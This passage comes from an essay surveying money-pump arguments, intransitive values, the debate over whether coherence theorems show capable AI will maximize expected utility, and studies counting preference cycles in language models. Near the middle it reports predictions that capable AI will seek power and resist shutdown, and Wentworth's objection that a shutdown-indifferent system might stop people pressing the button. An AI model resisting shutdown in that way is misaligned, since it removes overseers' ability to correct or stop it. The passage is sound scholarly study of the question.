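He compares the agent to a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences. But if the couple start with A, a trader could get the wife to swap A for C, then the husband to swap C for B, then the wife to swap B for A, and collect a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither is irrational.

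Gustafsson has a good reply to comparisons of this kind. The couple lose money because they disagree, but the professor has the same preferences at every step, so she ought to be able to coordinate her earlier and later choices. The cycle in her preferences prevents this. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether that makes them irrational.

Even if it does, the argument is about preferences, while Temkin's claim is about which outcomes are better. If all three verdicts about pain are true, the pump shows that acting on them one at a time can be costly. It doesn't show that any particular verdict is false.

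An agent that pays to go round in circles may not have cyclic preferences. *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that standard decision theory allows an agent to care about the whole sequence of states it passes through. An agent that enjoys cycling through the states could pay for every lap and get exactly what it wants.

Gustafsson assumes preferential invulnerability, so a single possible money pump is enough for his argument, and he does not claim that people are likely to meet one. But a designer who only wants to avoid losses needs to know how likely money pumps are. A system that makes one recommendation per patient may never face the series of offers a money pump requires, while a system that trades all day with other automated traders might face many, and some of those traders could learn to exploit it.

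### When the ranking depends on the menu

A money pump can work against an agent even if its ranking has no cycle on any single menu. In the mere addition paradox, when only two populations are available, the small, happy A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A. Suppose that when all three are available, A ranks first, B second and A+ third. The ranking on every menu is then transitive, as Handfield recommends.

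Now suppose that a planning system will bring about A unless it accepts one of three offers, made in order. The first is to settle the matter by accepting a slightly lower quality of life in A, the second is to switch to B, and the third is to switch to A+. As before, the offers end when it accepts one.

If the system ranks all the reachable results as one menu, A comes first, so it plans to refuse every offer. But by the last offer only A and A+ remain, and on that menu A+ is better. The system will keep A only if it remembers its plan or the original menu and lets that override its current ranking.

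If the system re-ranks the remaining options at each offer, it would choose A+ at the last offer. At the second offer it would therefore choose B, which it prefers to A+. At the first offer it would accept the lower quality of life in A to avoid ending up with B, even though it could have had A without that loss.

Changing how the system ranks the full menu would not make it safe. Suppose it ranks B first, A+ second and A last when all three are available. Starting from A, it would refuse to pay to keep A and would switch to B. But suppose it starts from B, and is offered first the chance to pay a small cost to keep B, then a switch to A+, then a switch to A. It would accept the last offer, because A is better than B when only those two remain. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to A, so it would choose A+ instead. Refusing the first offer would then lead to A+, so it would pay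 to keep B. Somebody could make the system pay to keep whichever population it ranks first on the full menu.

Gustafsson considers the objection that nobody could run such a pump on populations. If a person could have come into existence only through the exact chain of events that produced them, then two different series of choices could not lead to the same people. Gustafsson doubts the premise, because an equally strict claim about death, that each person could die only in the way they actually will, is implausible.

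Keeping to the original menu is not always right. Suppose that Erna, the polite dinner guest, prefers apples to oranges, and the bowl holds one of each. Her host offers her the orange first. If she declines it, another guest will eat it, and the host will then offer her the apple. If she keeps to her ranking of the full menu, she will wait for the apple. But by then it will be the last piece of fruit, and taking it would be rude. If she instead ranks her options afresh and looks ahead, she will take the orange, which seems the better choice.

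A designer therefore has to decide whether options that are no longer available still matter. They don't matter for Erna, because being polite depends on what is left for the other guests, but they may matter for inequality. If a planner turned down B yesterday and brings about A+ today, the worse-off people can still complain that the planner could have given them better lives. The sunk-cost reply is less convincing here, because the complaint is about how the planner treated them.

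Including the menu in the description of each outcome removes the pump but leaves this question open. The earlier ranking puts A+ first if its inequality is unavoidable, then A, then B, and A+ last if its inequality is avoidable. A system with this ranking will not pay to keep A. If inequality counts as avoidable whenever B was once on offer, the system refuses every offer and keeps A. If only current options count, the system turns down B and then chooses A+, because without B the inequality in A+ is unavoidable. It then gets the outcome it ranks highest by removing an option that would have helped someone, as the medical system did when it destroyed a dose of medicine.

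### What a transitive ranking would discard

Giving the agent one complete and transitive ranking of final outcomes would stop all these pumps. The agent would not need to remember plans or past offers, and a designer could predict its choice from the options in front of it. But the ranking would have to reject at least one verdict in each cycle, and the agent would then act against that verdict whenever it faced that choice. A money pump, by contrast, causes a loss only when the agent meets the right series of offers.

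In the pain example, the pump could leave the agent worse off by as little as one mosquito bite a month. If the agent gave up one of its verdicts to avoid the pump, it would either choose torture over mosquito bites or greatly prolong a pain for barely noticeable relief. Either change could do more harm than the pump, unless the agent is likely to meet exploiters often or lose a great deal to them.

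For the populations, a designer could use the ranking A, B, A+ on every menu. The system would then choose A over A+ even when B was impossible, leaving out people whose lives would be worth living and whose existence would make nobody else worse off. The ranking B, A+, A would avoid this, but the system would then choose B over A when those were the only options, lowering the quality of life of everyone in A to create more people.

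## Do coherence theorems assume transitivity?

Money pumps are usually part of an argument about what is rational, but some writers on AI safety use them to predict what AI systems will be like. They expect any sufficiently capable system to act as if it had a utility function, because a system without one would keep losing things it wants. If they are right, no such system would keep acting on a cycle of values.

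The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a system's preferences fit a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in several essays. In one of them, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on the website Arbital, he argues that many different theorems lead to the same conclusion, that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if it isn't visibly defeating its own aims, for example by paying a cent to have a switch thrown and another to have it thrown back.

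The coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So their behaviour will be that of expected utility maximizers.

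Many writers add that such systems will tend to seek power and resist shutdown. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the first premise.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley went through the results that other writers had cited. Most of them either assume transitivity or have nothing to do with preferences.

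| Result | What it shows | Role of transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms | An axiom |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | An axiom |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another result of the same kind | An axiom |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose money overall | None |
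| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | None |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | Presupposed |

The first three results do not involve losses, so they would still be true if nobody ever lost anything by having intransitive preferences.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they restrict only beliefs. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent sure that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and are certain to get back $1. A person whose judgments about pain form a cycle can avoid this mistake, because their probabilities may still be consistent.

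The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose a doctor has to treat a patient who has one of two diseases, without knowing which.

| Treatment | Utility if it is disease 1 | Utility if it is disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 9 |

Treatment Y is dominated, because tossing a coin between X and Z gives an expected utility of 5 whichever disease the patient has. Treatment X is undominated, and it maximizes expected utility if disease 1 is at least as likely as disease 2. In the general proof, each policy, including the random mixtures, is a point whose coordinates are its utilities under each disease. If a policy is undominated, no available point lies in the region of points that improve on it. A straight line can then separate that region from the available points, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities at which the policy maximizes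 expected utility.

The theorem starts from a table of utilities. Someone with Temkin's cycle of judgments about torture, a milder but longer pain, and a lifetime of extra mosquito bites could not fill in that table, because no three numbers would match those judgments. The theorem therefore cannot show that this person's policy is dominated. It presupposes completeness as well as transitivity, so Thornley makes the same point about people with preferential gaps.

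Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness and so mistakes the absence of cycles for transitivity. Omohundro also overlooks continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, and still pay the full penny if the risk were one in a trillion. That may be extravagant, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it has not suffered a certain loss for nothing.

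### Acyclic but not transitive

Suppose the baking-contest judge prefers a lemon cake to a lemon-and-chocolate cake, and the lemon-and-chocolate cake to a chocolate cake. The judge finds the lemon and chocolate cakes too different to compare, and slightly better icing on either would not make the judge prefer it. These preferences are acyclic, because the judge never prefers the chocolate cake to the lemon one, but they are not transitive, because the judge does not consider the lemon cake at least as good as the chocolate one.

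A trader could sell this judge two upgrades, from chocolate to mixed and from mixed to lemon. To start again, the trader has to get the judge from lemon back to chocolate. If the judge thought those two cakes equally good, a one-cent bribe would be enough. If there is a gap between them, the bribe doesn't make the judge prefer to switch, so the judge can refuse.

One of Thornley's critics proposed a cleverer pump, in which the trader starts by offering a free choice between lemon and chocolate. A judge who picks chocolate then buys both upgrades for a cent each, and ends up with the lemon cake and two cents less. Thornley replied that a judge who knows the offers in advance would foresee this and take the lemon cake at once. The critic pointed out that the judge would even pay a cent to take the lemon cake at once and avoid the later offers. Thornley was inclined to call that behaviour irrational,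 but it is not dominated, because in that version the lemon cake is never free. Thornley also became less sure that AI systems will know in advance what trades they will face. If they don't, the pump works, and there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

Another critic answered with a short theorem of the kind Thornley had said was missing. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to make it, and no round trip of swaps costs the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to swap A for B, and B for C, then someone must pay it to swap C for A. Otherwise the three swaps would be a money pump.

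This is a real theorem, but its conclusion is weaker than transitivity. An agent might pay $3 to swap its bicycle for a scooter and $2 to swap the scooter for a motorbike. To avoid the money pump, it must demand at least $5 to swap the motorbike back for the bicycle. But the theorem allows it to demand $10 to swap the bicycle directly for the motorbike. This agent loses no money on any round trip, even though it prefers the scooter to the bicycle and the motorbike to the scooter but does not prefer the motorbike to the bicycle.

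Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses a stronger condition, strong acyclicity, which forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference, even if every other link is a tie. The coffee drinker who couldn't taste one grain of sugar violates it by being indifferent between each cup and the next but preferring the first to the last. Strongly acyclic preferences may still have gaps, but the gaps can always be filled to produce a complete and transitive ranking. If the preferences have no gaps, they are already transitive. So deriving transitivity from the threat of money pumps also requires an argument for completeness.

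### A money pump for gaps

An agent always has to choose something, but its preferences can still be incomplete, because it can choose arbitrarily between options when it has a preferential gap between them. In Thornley's example, the gap is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and the agent still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. The agent starts with the egg and can swap it for the album. If it does, it can then swap the album for the egg less one dollar. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar poorer. Unlike in the pumps against cycles, the agent could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences.

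Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, the same rule that let the professor in the previous section keep her contract. An agent that gave up the egg for the album would then refuse the egg less a dollar. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it does not prefer that option to the album.

Gustafsson gives a version of the pump in which every step is forced. It relies on separability, under which swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar cannot be irrational, because the egg alone is no longer available. Making both swaps is irrational, though, because it wastes a dollar. If an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, the mistake must have been giving up the egg. Gustafsson concludes that an agent must keep an option whenever the alternative is a later choice between a worse version of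 it and something incomparable. He builds the forced pump from this requirement. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI needs a different premise: that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have lost. That is easy to doubt, because paying attention to those options protects the systems from the pump.

The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested another rule, to trade only for something one strictly prefers. That also defeats Chang's pump, but it can miss a free gain. Suppose the agent could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule, it would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar. Thornley's rule doesn't settle this case by itself, because an agent that keeps the egg at the start has not yet turned anything down.

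Petersen fixes this problem with a rule for choosing whole plans. The agent rules out any plan whose result is worse than another's, along with any plan that ties with one already ruled out. Of the plans that remain, it avoids any that was worse than another available plan at an earlier stage. In the example with the extra dollar, the agent rules out keeping the egg. In Chang's pump, it rules out the plan that loses a dollar, and if it takes the album, it keeps the album. Petersen proves that an agent with strongly acyclic preferences that follows this rule never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain. One version of the result covers agents that reason backwards from their last choice, even when they are uncertain what will happen.

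### The escape does not work for cycles

Thornley's argument that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only if the agent preferred B to C and the rule excluded B because A is better than B. By transitivity, A would then also be better than C. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so an agent that looks ahead would never have turned A down.

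This reasoning fails for the three pains. The agent can sensibly turn down torture, because it judges the mosquito bites better. When it then has to choose between the longer pain and the bites, the rule excludes the longer pain as worse than torture. The agent must take the bites, although it judges the longer pain better.

The rule may still protect such an agent from a particular pump, as it did the professor, but it does so by overriding one of the agent's own verdicts. Which verdict it overrides depends on what the agent happened to turn down first. An agent with gaps can follow the rule without giving up anything it prefers.

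If all three pains are available, each is worse than one of the others, so an agent following Petersen's rule rules out all of them and has no plan left. Petersen needs only strong acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity, but Temkin's cycle violates that too.

Menu-dependent values cause a different problem, because the rule needs a single answer to whether one option is worse than another. Suppose Erna, the polite dinner guest, passes up a bowl with an apple and an orange while she is still eating her main course. Another guest takes the orange, and Erna would now rather take nothing than the last apple. But when the bowl held both fruits, she ranked the apple above nothing, and she turned it down. If the rule uses that earlier ranking, it requires her to take the last apple.

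The possibility of safe agents without utility functions therefore helps Eckersley's case for leaving some outcomes unranked, but it doesn't help someone who wants an AI to act on all three judgments about pain.

### Incoherent yet not dominated

Many readers objected to Thornley's title. They said that every theorem has assumptions, and that it would be just as odd to say there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might not hold. One critic added that nobody holds the strong view Thornley was attacking, since a powerful AI could violate an axiom in some trivial way that never mattered. Thornley replied that the target was the weak claim that every agent without a utility function would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. No theorem on the list implies even that. The argument about the title is mostly about words, but Thornley is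 right that the missing assumptions matter, because completeness and transitivity are what is in dispute.

Yudkowsky replied that they were easy to supply. He argued that a money pump rules out cycles, and that where the agent has a gap, a trader can swap the two goods in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, since the agent has no preference against the swap. Adding the Complete Class Theorem would then give a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the first pump establishes only acyclicity, and that an agent with gaps can refuse the swaps.

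Yudkowsky then asked for an example of something such an agent would do that is incoherent but not dominated. He suggested that without one, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which can't be dominated because it doesn't want anything. Thornley described an agent with a gap between two options, and a third option slightly worse than one of them, but Yudkowsky wanted to know what the agent would do.

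Another reader suggested the case of an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has more of one fruit and no less of the other.

| Basket | Apples | Bananas |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 5 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 3 |

The agent always chooses basket P over basket R, but it sometimes chooses P over Q and sometimes Q over P, and it does the same with Q and R. No single utility function fits these choices, because P and Q would have to be tied, as would Q and R, and then P and R would be tied too. Yet the agent never ends up with a basket worse than one it could have had. If it gives up P for Q and is then offered R, it remembers P and refuses.

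This seems to answer Yudkowsky's request, but only for an observer who sees the agent restart many times. In the run just described, it acts exactly like an agent that ranks the baskets Q, P, R. One commenter proposed that an agent with gaps might always behave as if it had picked a utility function at random at the start and then stuck to it.

Petersen considers whether agents with gaps would lose them in this way over time. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. If an agent later meets options it had never considered, it may have to act as if it had a preference. For example, suppose an agent gave up the egg for the album and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap the album for the egg less a dollar.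 It must keep the album. Petersen proves limits on how far this can go. Suppose the options fall into separate groups, with everything comparable within a group and nothing comparable across groups. Then the agent's choice stays arbitrary among some set of options that includes at least one from each group.

Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down. Wentworth still objected that if such a system chooses a plan at the start and then follows it as though its preferences were complete, it might choose one in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that gaps alone would not prevent this, but pointed to further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

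A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, tried to state and prove the missing result. It conjectured that in games where a single player moves repeatedly, any strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated. The post then disproved this conjecture with a game about a hidden whole number. The player gets nothing for passing, a loss for naming the hidden number, and a gain for naming any other number.

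Passing is not dominated, because any number the player names could be the hidden one. But no expected utility maximizer would pass. Suppose the loss is a million times as large as the gain. Whatever probabilities the player assigns, only finitely many numbers can have a chance of one in two million or more of being the hidden one, so the player could name any other number and expect to come out ahead. A commenter objected that passing is still foolish. That may be true, but the reason can't be that passing is dominated.

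The counterexample needs a game with no limit on its length. The post notes that the conjecture holds when only one move matters, by the Complete Class Theorem, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. In every version of the conjecture, the post assumes that preferences between outcomes are transitive, because its author finds this intuitive. So even a proof of the full conjecture would not have shown that an agent with cyclic preferences must give them up.

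### Would a capable AI become coherent anyway?

Even without a theorem, capable systems might tend towards a utility function. An agent with a single complete ranking doesn't need to remember what it has turned down, so it may be simpler to build. Thornley accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly disputes that money pumps would turn other kinds of agent into expected utility maximizers.

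That would depend on the drawbacks of the change. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have serious drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. One drawback is the computation required. A planner might prefer road networks that allow a short tour of every city, but checking whether a large network allows one can take impractically long. The paper cites a 2022 result by Camara that for many utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a utility function has to approximate. It could satisfy the axioms perfectly by pursuing a simpler goal, but then it would do badly at the original one.

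The costs also depend on what the agent cares about. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) considers systems with absolute prohibitions, for example against killing. A pump argument shows that such a system will bring about a worse outcome than it could have. But if it gives up the better outcome because reaching it would require killing, it has done what it cares about most, so it is no worse off by its own standards. Barrington adds that training need not push the system to drop the prohibition. If its reward penalizes every unacceptable risk of killing, even when nobody dies, it gets more reward by keeping the prohibition.

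The same reasoning applies to cyclic preferences, but the result is less welcome to anyone who wants to preserve them. The preferences that training favours depend on the reward, and a standard reward model ranks all responses transitively. A language model trained on one may acquire transitive preferences because its developers chose that kind of reward model, even if it never meets anyone who could exploit cyclic ones. Its transitivity would then be no evidence that the people who supplied the judgments had transitive values.

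### From machines to human values

The debate runs together three claims that need separate support:

- Rationality requires transitive preferences.
- Capable AI systems will come to have transitive preferences.
- Human values are transitive.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes an argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent that acts on human values must eventually turn them into a utility function, because rationality requires maximizing expected utility and intelligence implies rationality. The paper rejects these premises. Even if we accept them, the agent could not turn those values into a utility function without changing them, because any utility function must contradict at least one of the three judgments about pain.

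Suppose first that rationality requires transitivity. Thornley takes no position on this, and the critics of completeness offer little support for denying it. *Beyond Preferences* endorses a weaker standard, that it must be possible to extend a person's preferences into a complete and transitive ranking, but this standard still excludes cycles. However, people can fail to meet a requirement of rationality, just as they can make mistakes in arithmetic, so the requirement doesn't show that their values are transitive.

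A defender could add the premise that a rational person always prefers the better of two outcomes. If all three verdicts about pain were true, such a person would have cyclic preferences, which rationality forbids, so the verdicts can't all be true. This argument is valid, and it is probably the best way to get from claims about rational preference to claims about value. But the money pump does not settle whether the added premise is true, and someone who accepts Temkin's three verdicts has a reason to reject it. They could say that when betterness is cyclic, anyone whose preferences match it can be exploited, so a rational person will sometimes not prefer the better outcome.

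Even if capable AI systems come to have transitive preferences, those preferences could differ from ours. One system might rank the pains so that torture comes out best, and another so that the mosquito bites do. Neither could be money-pumped, and money-pump arguments would give no reason to prefer one to the other. If human values do contain cycles, designers would face a problem, because a capable system with transitive preferences could not keep those values intact. It would then be more urgent to ask people which judgment they would give up, before training settles the matter by accident.

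Another response is to stop treating human preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences* proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. It also suggests that a system could have complete preferences within each task but incomplete preferences across tasks. A system that added up its rewards across tasks would have a reason to steer its user towards easier requests, and incomplete preferences would remove that reason.

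Complete preferences within a task would not accommodate the judgments about pain, because the whole cycle can arise within one task, such as advising a patient on treatments. A norm could do better, for example by requiring a medical assistant to describe the options, point out that people's judgments about them conflict, and leave the decision to the patient. The assistant could follow that norm without ranking the pains. But a system that has to act on its own, for instance when the patient is unconscious, must pick a treatment, and people negotiating a norm for that case would face the same conflict among their judgments.

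## How transitive are language models' own choices?

The coherence argument predicts that capable AI systems tend towards having a utility function. If so, their choices should contain few cycles. Researchers test this on language models by asking a model to choose between many pairs of options and counting how often three options form a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

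### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The researchers told each model to reply only "A" or "B". Because many models favour either the first or the second option regardless of what it is, the researchers asked each question several times in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won.

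They then fitted a scale to the choices. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility varies from one choice to the next. The chance that x wins against y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 point higher and both variances are 1, x wins 76 per cent of the time. If both variances are 4, x wins only 64 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, has no separate variance for each option.

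Larger models' choices fitted the scale better and formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples were cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

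Part of the fall in cycles may only reflect larger models being more decisive. Suppose a model ranks outcome A above B and B above C, and its choice on each pair independently follows this transitive ranking with probability q. Its choices form a cycle if it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which has probability q²(1 − q), or if it makes the opposite choice on all three pairs, which has probability q(1 − q)². These add up to q(1 − q), which is 21 per cent when q is 70 per cent, 9 per cent when q is 90 per cent, and 1 per cent when q is 99 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more confidently, so the cycle rate would have fallen even if every model had a transitive ranking.

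### Making models do what they choose

Models don't receive the items they pick, such as the kayak, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from users of the website Quora. For the other 20, the researchers let models write about anything, then used a language model to compose questions that those texts could answer. Nearly every model preferred these 20 questions to the Quora questions.

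Each model received 900 pairs, which form 2,400 triples. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's score on an index of general capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate.

Position bias explains part of this trend. The researchers randomised the order of the two questions and counted cycles in the raw choices. If a model always picked the first option, its choices between the questions would be random, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. Some models came close to this. In another experiment, with professional tasks from nine economic sectors, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1.

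Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that, given two equally attractive options, would pick the one in a particular position at least 76 per cent of the time. For the Quora-style questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, which could also be due to chance.

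Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. Their view is reasonable if the question is whether somebody could exploit the model, since a trader could choose the order of the options. But a cycle caused by position bias is not evidence about the model's values, because being listed first doesn't make an outcome better.

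Position bias can also look like menu-dependent value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 for choices between portfolios. It also tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which menu-dependent value violates. Gemma 4 scored only 0.122 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.322. But both models also almost completely failed to treat two identical portfolios alike, so their choices probably changed with the menu because of each option's position in the list.

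Cycles seem to be more common when models judge the quality of long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. These rates are not directly comparable with the other figures, because the test excludes some triples in which one answer beats the other two. Such triples cannot be cycles, so excluding them raises the rate.

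### What a good fit leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested how well fitted scales predict choices that were not used to fit them. They tested seven models on four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

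Some of these choices must have been easy. The options included saving one cockroach and saving 60, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. A scale can also be highly accurate even when the choices contain a cycle. Temkin's series from torture to mosquito bites contains 51 judgments, and a scale that contradicted only one of them would match 98 per cent of them.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the scales predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. Each pair had one text written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one written for an outcome from the bottom third. Other language models then judged the two texts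 without knowing which outcome each was written for.

| Comparison | Share of decided contests won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| Calling the writer "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Only the top result is indistinguishable from chance. Prompting could make the models write better or worse, but promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. The models may still have preferences, just as a translator who works equally hard for every client may like some clients' causes more than others. The finding leaves open whether the scale describes a model's values or only a stable way of answering one kind of question.

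In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested coherence differently, using medical decisions. They asked four models how likely a patient was to have a certain condition and, separately, asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the decisions. If the penalty was 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, a model that minimized the expected penalty would rule out the condition when its probability was below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it above 50 per cent, and defer in between.

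The models' decisions matched their own fitted costs in 61 to 82 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues describe this as only moderate coherence, while Yamin and colleagues call it "substantial but imperfect". A mismatch does not by itself show that a model's choices are cyclic. A match can also be trivial, because a model that always deferred would perfectly match a deferral cost of zero, and some models deferred nearly every decision in some settings.

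The decisions became much more consistent when the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's decisions then matched its fitted costs in every case, up from 75 per cent. But the fitted costs also changed, and the models became less willing to defer. One set of costs could therefore describe GPT-5's decisions under the new prompt but not under both prompts. Menu-dependent value is similar in that each menu has its own utility function. But in this experiment the patients and the options stayed the same, and the only new information was the model's own estimate.

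### One ordering or several

A language model may give different answers to the same question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that this doesn't by itself make the model's decisions irrational. The model could have a single ranking and make errors, or its ranking could vary from one answer to the next.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that a model's ranking often varies. The researchers gave seven models every pair from each of four sets of 50 items, and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. They varied the wording of the questions and presented each pair in both orders. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather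 than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their statistical test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires, for example, that if a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it chooses A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly all cases, the models' choices broke this condition more than choices from a single noisy ranking would, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

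Choices can break this condition without forming a cycle, however. They can even break it while following a single ranking, if some options have noisier utilities than others, as the scale used by Mazeika and colleagues allows. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.5 for the others. Then A beats B 63 per cent of the time, B beats C 92 per cent and A beats C 74 per cent. The condition requires A to beat C at least 92 per cent of the time, although all three results agree with the ranking A, B, C. Failing the test is therefore evidence against a single scale with equal noise for every option, but not against a single scale on which the noise varies between options.

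Chawla and colleagues also fitted a model with up to five scales, in which each answer uses one scale drawn at random. In most cases it predicted choices on held-back pairs at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and the isotopes. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five scales, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one, which favoured children and pregnant women. A similar scale accounted for 59 per cent of human answers to the same dilemmas, and a scale that favoured doctors and executives accounted for 26 per cent. These answers came from many people, so different people may have used different scales, rather than any one person using several.

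Inconsistent answers may not always reflect a model's values. On the factual questions, most of the models also seemed to use several rankings of city populations, although only one is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Partial knowledge seems to explain this better than a variety of values does, and similar confusion could affect answers about jokes or car crashes.

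But a mixture of transitive rankings cannot explain every cycle. If a model drew each answer from such a mixture, its percentages around a cycle of three would add up to at most 200, as they would for a population of consistent people. In the three-pain example they add up to 271. Looking for totals above 200 would therefore be a better way to search for comparative values than counting cycles.

### Cycles in people's choices

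The best-known experiment on intransitive human choice resembles Temkin's series of pains. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

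Tversky showed the chance of winning only as a shaded slice of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Many participants chose the gamble with the larger prize when they compared neighbours but the one with the better odds when they compared a with e, so their most frequent choices formed a cycle. Voorhoeve thinks the same habit explains the judgments about pain.

Tversky selected eight participants from a group of 18 because their earlier answers suggested they would choose in this way. The experiment therefore shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

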